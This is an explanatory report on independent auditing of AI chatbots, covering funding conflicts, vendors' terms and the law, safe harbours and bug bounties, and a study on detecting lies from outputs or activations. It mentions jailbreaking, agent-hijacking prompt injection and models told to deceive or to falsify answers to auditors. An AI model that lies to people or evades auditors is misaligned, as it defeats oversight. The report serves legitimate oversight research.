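Most of the money comes from readers. The table draws on Consumer Reports' *Financials* and Which?'s *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers’ Association* (2025). The staff figures come from a CBS News report from a few years ago and Open Charities' *Consumers' Association* (the legal name of Which?).

| | Consumer Reports | Which? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year ending | 31 May 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
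| Income | $244.4m (operating) | £83.7m |
| Subscriptions and other trading | $208.3m | £81.5m |
| Donations and grants | $32.5m in contributions | £30,000 |
| Members | 4.59m, down about 5% | 500,063, down 4.1% |
| Products tested in the year | over 2,300 | 3,390 |
| Staff | nearly 600 | 643 |

Subscription money steers testers towards popular products, because subscribers want to know what to buy. Some of it also has to be spent on finding more subscribers. Consumer Reports spent $56.2 million on promotion and marketing in the year, well above what it spends on testing. But the main reason to trust this way of paying for tests is that a manufacturer that dislikes a review can't cancel 4.59 million people's subscriptions.

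Consumer Reports and Which? both refuse advertising but earn money from companies. At Which?, income from sources other than subscriptions rose from £18 million to £21 million, a quarter of the total, while subscription income fell. Some of this comes from manufacturers, who can pay to put the Which? logo in their advertisements when a product earns a "Best Buy" rating. Which? also takes a commission on some purchases readers make through its links.

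Which?'s *Our statement of editorial independence* says that a separate team sells the logos, and only after the researchers have finished their ratings. Researchers and editors alone choose what to test. They buy products as any shopper would, so a company cannot stop a test by withholding samples, though on a page for businesses Which? says it buys "almost every product" it tests. These rules protect the ratings of individual products fairly well. They do less about the general incentive to find products to endorse, since an organisation that sells endorsements earns nothing from a category in which every product is bad.

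Consumer Reports has a smaller problem of the same kind. In its appeal for donations, it says that members and donors, not corporations, fund all its work. Yet it also sells subscriptions to its test and survey data, and it seeks manufacturers among its customers. It defends this by saying that it chooses and buys the products itself and puts all the fees towards its mission. Its published accounts combine these sales with ordinary subscriptions, so readers cannot tell how much manufacturers pay.

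These organisations have another conflict of interest when they test AI, because chatbots compete with them for readers. Which? links its falling subscription income to changes in how people find reviews, including their growing use of AI. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* warns that chatbots trained on fake reviews will pass on bad advice, and says Consumer Reports is developing its own products to address this. So when Which? reported that chatbots gave poor advice about money, it was criticising a free rival to a service it sells. There is no sign that its experts marked unfairly, but the conflict strengthens Google's complaint that it could not see all the answers.

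### Public money and large donors

The West German government founded Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main consumer tester, with public money in 1964. It is an independent foundation, and the state has since supported it with yearly grants and endowment capital. It sells magazines and online test results, and buys its samples anonymously in shops. It carries no advertising, and the grants partly make up for the lost income. A government can decide not to renew a yearly grant but would find it much harder to take back an endowment, so yearly grants give politicians more influence.

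The main public tester of AI in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no such protection. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), by Hatheway, a graduate student of technology policy, discusses the office. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the current administration reorganised it. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It therefore depends on the developers' consent, much as a contracted evaluator does, though it doesn't depend on their money.

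Newsrooms that investigate algorithms often rely on philanthropy, because an investigation can take months and may never attract enough readers to pay for itself. The Markup started with $20 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, along with grants from foundations. A gift of that size lets reporters build their own tools and recruit a panel of users, which SpeechMap could not do on its budget. But it also leaves a newsroom vulnerable if one or two donors stop giving. In 2024 The Markup joined CalMatters, a larger non-profit newsroom that covers California politics, and continued to publish under its own name.

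### A watchdog tests its funder

The Oversight Board's study is a good test of whether an audit can be independent of its funder, because Meta pays for the Board and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the ten models.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board gave each model seven requests about 40 leaders and institutions, four in each of ten countries, and repeated every request five times. Two of the requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused these 34% of the time when the target was in one of the five repressive countries and 14% of the time when it was in one of the five permissive ones. Refusal rates hardly differed between the two groups of countries for the other five requests, which asked for opinions about the targets or for writing that justified or joked about violence against them.

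After allowing for variation between models, countries and targets, the study estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other replies) were 8.6 times as high for the repressive countries as for the permissive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The models tested were clearly more reluctant to criticise repressive governments, but ten countries are too few to show precisely how much more. The Board counts Taiwan as permissive, yet it drew the fifth-highest refusal rate, above that of one repressive country.

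Meta's Llama 4 Maverick performed poorly. It refused none of the requests for criticism in permissive countries but 30% of those in repressive ones. It wrote every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles, but refused every one against Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Among the models for which the study gives both rates, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a wider gap, refusing 16% of requests in permissive countries and 59% in repressive ones. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group.

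Some of the study's other figures conflict. In the text, Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refuses a request for criticism, but in a table its refusal rate for Taiwan is 25%. This looks like carelessness rather than favouritism, since Meta's figures are consistent and unflattering throughout.

The Oversight Board defends its independence mainly by pointing to how it is funded. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back, and trustees separate from Meta decide how to spend it. The Board says Meta contributed $130 million when the trust began in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. It also says that Meta had no role in the study and that Meta's model went through the same analysis as the other nine.

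An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid to fund the Oversight Board, but Meta still decides whether to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. It also reports that staff expected another round of layoffs.

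In late May 2026, two months after the researchers queried the models and two months before they published, the Board's co-chair announced that Meta had committed enough extra money to keep the Board running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The statement gave no amount, but Reuters reported $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Meta's previous commitment was for at least $30 million a year over three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The Board was therefore preparing to criticise Meta's model while its future depended on Meta's next funding decision, and it counts in the Board's favour that it published the 30% figure anyway.

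The Board's defence does not address a second conflict of interest. Platformer reports that one option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. If so, the companies in the study are also possible customers. The study recommends that they check their models for effects on human rights, and Suzor calls for "continuous assessment and oversight from independent experts", which fairly describes what the Board does for Meta. This does not make the refusal counts wrong. The Board published its request templates, and a sceptic could resend them for a few hundred dollars. The conflict matters more for the recommendations, because there the Board is arguing for a kind of service it might one day sell.

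### Investors, commissions and credits

LMArena has gone further than any other volunteer-based project in turning testing into a business. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that vendors quote when they release models. In 2025 the founders formed a company and raised $100 million from investors at a valuation of $600 million. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

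This money pays for engineers and a lot of computing, and the public can still use the site for free. But investors expect a return, so LMArena sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks. One of its lead investors, Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in Mistral and xAI, which have models in the ranking. LMArena has promised that its leaderboard will never favour any provider. Visitors cast the votes, so staff cannot simply give a model a better score, but they do decide which models appear, how often, and on what terms vendors may test unreleased models in private. LMArena still depends on visitors' votes, but it does not pay them for voting and is no longer accountable to them.

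FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2024, led to a dispute about disclosure. It is a benchmark, not an audit, but it raises the same question of independence. OpenAI had paid for it, and Epoch made this public only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

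Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, accepted that Epoch should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. He defended the benchmark on the grounds that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was keeping back a set OpenAI had not seen. The verbal promise is weak protection because outsiders cannot check what goes into a company's training data. The hidden set is much better, because a model that had only memorised the other answers would do noticeably worse on it.

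Epoch later ran its own test of the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different model in December, and the two tests used different settings and selections of problems. Epoch was nevertheless willing to publish a disappointing result for its sponsor. Its record resembles the Oversight Board's in this respect, except that readers always knew who paid the Board.

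Hatheway reports that the contracted evaluator METR receives compute credits from the AI companies it works with, which let it run their models for free. METR defends this by saying that it takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations. The distinction has some merit, because credits can't be used to pay salaries and cost a vendor less than their face value. But they also spare METR a large expense, since it sets models long tasks that use far more computing than SpeechMap's single requests.

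But credits are useful only for testing the vendor that gave them, and the vendor can stop giving them. If one company is generous with credits and another is not, an evaluator may test the generous one more thoroughly and find more wrong with it. Paying the normal price, as SpeechMap does, avoids the problem, but volunteers can afford this only when the audit is made up of short requests.

Hatheway argues that university researchers rely on partnerships with companies for computing power, and that this affects which questions they ask. She proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computers, funded jointly by governments and philanthropists so that neither has too much influence. The design is sensible, though CAISI's history suggests that the government funding would need protection from changes of administration.

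### When money runs short

Consumer Reports made an operating loss of $17.5 million in the year to May 2024. It returned to a small surplus the next year by spending about $20 million less. Spending on advocacy and education fell by a quarter, from $16.3 million to $12.2 million, while spending on content rose slightly. It therefore protected the reviews that subscribers pay for and cut the campaigning that might turn a bad review into a new rule. Which? went from 685 employees in 2023 to 643 in 2025, yet it tested over 100 more products in 2025 than in 2024.

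The reasons volunteer projects shrink or stop are much harder to establish. Few publish accounts, and when one stops, an outsider usually can't tell whether it ran out of money or its founder found a new job. SpeechMap has kept going, but its developer delayed replacing the old judge for some time, and then replaced it mainly to control costs. SpeechMap also has no investments like those that helped Consumer Reports through the year of its loss. Those investments gained $43.7 million, so Consumer Reports finished the year with $17.1 million more than it had at the start.

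## What outsiders are permitted to test

A car tester can buy a car from a dealership at the normal price without the manufacturer learning who bought it. The tester then owns the car and can take its engine apart or drive it into a wall. The manufacturer may complain about the review, or even sue over it, but it can't take the car back.

To test a commercial chatbot, outsiders must open an account, accept the vendor's terms and send their questions to the vendor's computers. The vendor can close the account halfway through the audit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that chatbots are harder to study than social media because their output is not public and testers need accounts to see it.

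Outsiders have the most freedom to test a model when its vendor publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. They can then download the model and run it privately, with no account to lose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why so much outside testing had concentrated on Meta's Llama models. But the public cannot download the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which far more people use.

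### What the terms forbid

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. All six vendors reserved the right to suspend or end an account over a breach, but none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty. All except Google explicitly banned reverse engineering and jailbreaking (wording a request to get round a model's safeguards).

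A tester can break a vendor's terms just by asking a question. Vendors ban requests for harmful content and also hold users responsible for the replies, so someone who asks for hate speech to test a model's safeguards has arguably broken the terms even if the model refuses. Most of SpeechMap's requests are less risky because they ask for help with political arguments, which ordinary customers also want.

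Some less obvious clauses could also affect auditors. Every vendor except DeepSeek prohibited users from training models on the output, a ban that could apply to an auditor who trains a small grading model on saved replies. Mistral barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Mistral probably wrote that clause for businesses, but Pandit and colleagues found it did not distinguish businesses from individual consumers.

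Vendors also restrict automated use of their apps. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether health chatbots give different advice to patients with different backgrounds and beliefs, but they published an account of the obstacles instead. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the websites. An API would have avoided most of these restrictions, but it might also have bypassed the account history and other personal signals whose effects the team wanted to measure.

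Companies enforce their terms unevenly. Longpre and colleagues say OpenAI's enforcement is often lax, but they also know of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney suspended during public-interest work. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether each suspension was reasonable. In one public case, Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who was showing that its generator reproduced copyrighted images. Such suspensions can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. The company also blocks the tester's old credit card and email address, which makes it harder to open a new account.

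### What the law adds

In the United States, testers worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Companies can sue under it and prosecutors can bring charges. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that people who probe live AI systems could face both lawsuits and criminal charges. At the time, courts disagreed about how broadly to read the Act.

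The danger has since eased. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms, had brought the case with other researchers, some of whom wanted to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), though NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) notes that the decision did not fully end researchers' fears.

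Jailbreaking a chatbot looks even less like hacking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of a model that refuses to write a password cracker but agrees when the user claims to be teaching a security class. The user has not broken any code or stolen a password, so applying the Act would be a stretch. OpenAI still made the accusation when *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

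Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in AI systems. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning, fairly, that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201.

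Testers often tell a model things that are not true, so *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises anti-fraud law as another possible risk. Housing testers also pretend to want to rent a flat. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a tester who was lied to because of race could sue under the Fair Housing Act, and no comparable ruling supports people who test chatbots.

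Privacy law matters little when auditors write all the questions themselves, but it matters more when they collect volunteers' real conversations, which may contain details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Some requests are illegal even if the vendor permits them. Longpre and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions, knowingly generating certain kinds of image can be a crime, even as a test.

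For a volunteer who only sends written questions, then, a closed account is a much likelier outcome than a lawsuit.

### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that vendors give good-faith researchers two kinds of protection, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules for disclosing their findings, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because a vendor that has promised not to sue can still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

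The legal protection would depend on what researchers did rather than who they were, so an unaffiliated volunteer could qualify. The technical protection is harder to design because the vendor has to recognise research while it is happening. The proposal suggests letting universities or non-profits approve accounts, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

The best evidence for the proposal is a comparison of policies at seven companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. None offered comprehensive protection. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the researchers found an appeals process only at Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right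 to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The evidence that the terms deter research is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some of them said they had chosen tamer topics to avoid trouble. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who had given up or never started, so it could understate the problem. The sample could also overstate the problem, since people with grievances had a reason to join the project.

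The proposal had one early success when OpenAI, after reading a draft, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The link between the draft and the change rests on the authors' account, but the timing and wording fit. The word "academic" leaves volunteers without a university post unsure whether they qualify.

Government advisers also came to support the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) agreed that vendors' terms suppress safety research and recommended looking to the protections that cybersecurity testers have. In the same year, 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. According to a summary by Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, many researchers report nothing, or tell one developer about a flaw that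 affects several. The authors call for safe harbours from vendors and a central system that passes reports to every company concerned. They also urge governments to favour buying AI systems that outsiders have evaluated.

### Who offers protection now

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

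A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis" and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, make it known that the research was in good faith.

This goes well beyond the security-only promises of 2024, but it has limits. The statement covers research that the tester reports to the company, and it does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open. A business that has built its product on another vendor's model cannot authorise tests of that model. The tester must also use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. A volunteer who shows that a model gives dangerous medical advice would easily qualify. SpeechMap often criticises models for being too cautious, and it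 is less clear that this would count.

Adoption of the AI safe harbour is voluntary. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic among its customers, but the company does not appear to have adopted the safe harbour for its main bounty programme. The entry for it is blank in Anthropic's bounty rules dated 7 May 2026. The programme covers infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, for which Anthropic provides an email address. Anthropic still decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, two years after Longpre and colleagues criticised that practice. Researchers must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a vulnerability.

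OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March. It accepts, for example, attacks in which text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. The 2024 DEF CON contest similarly required repeated failures. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case and runs private campaigns on particular dangers. In one such campaign, participants look for ways to extract dangerous biological information. OpenAI chooses the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they help to make the model safer but cannot freely publish an audit of it.

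Most of the industry offers less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Theft of a model was in scope 90% of the time, harmful output 45%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. Yet most of the 320 public incidents the paper examined involving these companies concerned unsafe content. Vendors are therefore least likely to invite reports about the problems that outside auditors usually look for.

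Contracted evaluators can negotiate their own protection, which volunteers cannot do because they have no contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts include a safe harbour for evaluators who keep to agreed methods, but concedes that this would make the contracts slower and more expensive to arrange.

### Why vendors want limits

A request for help making a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a safety researcher or from someone who wants to make one. If vendors exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, malicious users would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty with protecting researchers' accounts.

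Competitors can also pose as ordinary users. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots. The rivals would have struggled to distinguish these accounts from a charity's test accounts or those of real teenagers in trouble based on the messages alone. HackerOne's statement addresses one version of this problem by treating attempts to copy a system for a competing product as a sign of bad faith.

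NTIA adds that outsiders with access to a system's components could expose trade secrets, weaken the controls that prevent misuse or reveal personal data. It concludes that vendors need to vet researchers before granting some kinds of access. Vendors also want time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, which is reasonable if describing the flaw would let others exploit it.

These are strong reasons to control tests of dangerous capabilities, and stronger reasons to control access to internal records. They do little to justify closing someone's account for requesting a rude limerick about a president. They also don't justify making the vendor the only judge of a researcher's good faith, when a university or an independent panel could assess it.

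Vendors can choose to make exceptions. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for permission to do work that its safeguards normally block, and its *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adjust the rules for certain government customers.

### What has happened to testers

The best-known disputes involve social media companies, which outsiders were auditing well before chatbots became popular. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names and advertisements were already public. A Commission official then told Facebook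 that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research, which greatly weakened Facebook's legal argument.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, used a similar extension to study which posts Instagram favoured. It says that Facebook, Instagram's owner, accused it in May 2021 of breaching the terms of service and European privacy law, and hinted at formal action. AlgorithmWatch closed the project in July and deleted the data because it could not afford to fight Facebook. Facebook denied threatening to sue. Both accounts may be sincere, but even a vague warning from a company that large can end a small audit.

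In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform and has since tested chatbots. X alleged that the group had collected posts in breach of X's terms, gained improper access to data and driven away advertisers. The group called the suit an attempt to silence criticism. A federal judge in California dismissed it in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

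OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits in 2025 as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to his home and that it demanded private messages about a California AI bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups' opposition to its restructuring, and pointed out that Encode had supported part of his case in court. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. The subpoenas were not a response to any test of a model, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI punishes auditors. But many small organisations both investigate and campaign, and answering a subpoena costs them money even if they have nothing to hide.

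A vendor's safe harbour would not protect a researcher from a visa ban. In December 2025 the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, two leaders of the German group HateAid, and the heads of the Global Disinformation Index and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. European officials and the groups rejected the accusation and called the bans an attack on free speech. The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, a permanent resident living in the United States, sued. Within days a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining or deporting him.

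### A right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health.

The Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Researchers, including those from non-profits, can ask for data that is already public on the platform if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Non-public data is available only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and apply through a national regulator, which excludes most volunteers. This second route opened only in October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms came under the Act.

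The first route has worked badly. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers, partly through terms that barred them from collecting public data themselves. The fine matters to auditors because it implies that the law can override a company's terms of service.

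It is doubtful how far any of this applies to chatbots. The Act covers platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that only answers questions is not clearly either. ChatGPT's search feature has the strongest case for being covered, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for it in the EU in the six months to September 2025. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Grok operates inside X, a designated platform, so its public replies there are easier to bring under Article 40 than its private ones.

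Even if the Commission designated a chatbot, Article 40 would not give auditors what they most need. Only vetted researchers could request records of private conversations, because these are not public data. The article also covers only data the company holds, so it would not give auditors a right to send the model thousands of test questions or to keep the account that sends them.

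## What can be learned from outputs alone

Volunteers normally have only black-box access. They can show that a model writes rude limericks about one president and refuses to write them about another, but not why. They also can learn nothing about unreleased models. Contracted evaluators sometimes get more access, but in return they usually let the vendor read their reports before publication and remove parts of them.

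### From replies to company records

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers, and each layer does calculations on the numbers it receives from the one before. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The software converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. An auditor may see only the finished reply, or some of the earlier stages as well. The vendor also has its own records, which are separate from the model.

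| What the auditor sees | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Replies | Does the model refuse more requests about one government than about another? |
| Output probabilities | Was a refusal almost certain, or a close call? |
| Internal activations | Does the model process a lie differently from an honest answer? |
| Weights and training data | Where did the model pick up the behaviour? |
| Company records and staff | Did the vendor know about the problem, and what did it do? |

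Auditors who can't see a model's output probabilities can roughly estimate them by sending the same request many times. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of starting its reply with "I can't". An auditor who sees the probabilities can learn this from one request. With replies alone, the margin of error is still about 9 percentage points after 100 requests. Even auditors who see the probabilities need to read the replies, because some models open with a refusal and then answer anyway.

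Repeating a prompt doesn't show auditors the model's activations, but anyone with suitable hardware can read them if the model's weights are public, as Llama's are. Public weights still don't give auditors access to the company's emails about whether the model was ready to release.

### Whether more questions can replace more access

Arguments about access tend to focus on how far vendors should open their models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also asked whether an auditor could make up for a closed model with more queries or more computing power.

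The researchers simulated three audits. In each one they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had to work with and how many adjustable parameters it contained, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If ten times as many queries made up for not seeing a layer, for example, an auditor could buy queries instead of bargaining with the vendor for access to that layer.

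The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a recruitment tool approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) to have gaps of different sizes. Each probe estimated a classifier's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

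More queries cut the average error of these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. As the researchers note, internal access should help little, because the gap is a property of the outputs and can be calculated from them alone.

Volunteers can measure such a gap without a probe by averaging the answers directly, but they need a lot of answers. For the recruitment tool, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates and n is the number of applicants tested in each group. With 50 applicants per group, the margin is about 19 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the tool treats men and women alike. With 1,000 per group, it falls to about 4 points. A volunteer who has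 to choose between asking for activations and paying for another thousand replies is better off paying for the replies.

### Spotting a falsified answer

In the second audit, the vendor cheated by sometimes returning the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. It is as if a lender, asked whether its model would approve Ms Brown, gave the model's answer about Mr Green. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this test. For each falsified answer, they picked the most similar case on which the classifier reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence, which made the cheating hard to spot.

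They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" looks the same for Ms Brown as for Mr Green. Recognising a false "yes" for Ms Brown would require already knowing how this classifier treats her, which is what the auditor was trying to find out.

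Access to more than the classifier's answers improved detection. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the last internal layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and retains more information about which case the classifier really processed. These gains brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is still weak. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data made little difference.

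The test was harder than a real audit in one way, because the probe judged each answer by itself, while a real auditor could compare the vendor's answers with those that ordinary customers receive. It was easier in another way, because the vendor handed over real activations, though from the wrong case, and a determined cheat might falsify those too. Goyal and colleagues reply that faking several layers convincingly is harder than faking one answer, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

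### Catching a model in a lie

The third audit used real language models, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Their weights are public, so the researchers could examine their internals without permission. The replies came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each exchange, the system prompt contained an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

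With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one internal layer, they reached 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and no deeper layer added more than 0.01. If this held for commercial models, a vendor could give auditors most of what they need for this task by revealing a single layer.

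The averages hide large differences between models. From the text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma could be badly wrong for Mistral.

Even a detector that scores 0.98 can be wrong about most of the replies it flags when lies are rare. A detector of about that quality might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If a model lied in 10 of 1,000 replies, the detector would catch 9 lies and flag about 50 honest replies, so roughly 85% of the flagged replies would be honest.

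The probes did far worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models picked a different answer from their usual one because the user had expressed a harmful intention. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in this test, no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies for some other reason.

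The 0.92 and 0.90 figures are weaker evidence for deeper access than they look, because the difference is small and the text-only probe was crude. It received a compressed count of the tokens in the question and the reply, and had no reference material. A volunteer with a reference book would spot many false answers that it missed. A volunteer can't tell from one false answer whether the model was lying or mistaken, but Liars' Bench faced the same problem and based its labels largely on how the models answered under other conditions. A volunteer can do this too, by asking the question once with the suspicious wording and once without. For the lies that the probes failed to detect on Llama and Mistral, this paired test would probably work better than looking at activations.

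The study's scale limits how much it reveals about commercial chatbots. The classifiers in the first two audits were tiny programs that the researchers trained on synthetic data, with five numbers describing each case. The third audit used a single task and benchmark conversations, and the researchers had no access to the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Their charts of how resources trade off show the best result on the test data from each set of 64 runs, which overstates the probes' performance. The probes also couldn't choose a question based on the previous answer, as human testers constantly do. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

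### What volunteers can and cannot settle

Volunteers can settle questions about how a released system treats its users. They can measure how often it refuses, whether it treats two groups differently, and whether its answers are correct. They can also show that it doesn't do what the vendor promised in its documentation. For all of these, a larger and better chosen set of test questions helps more than access to the model's internals.

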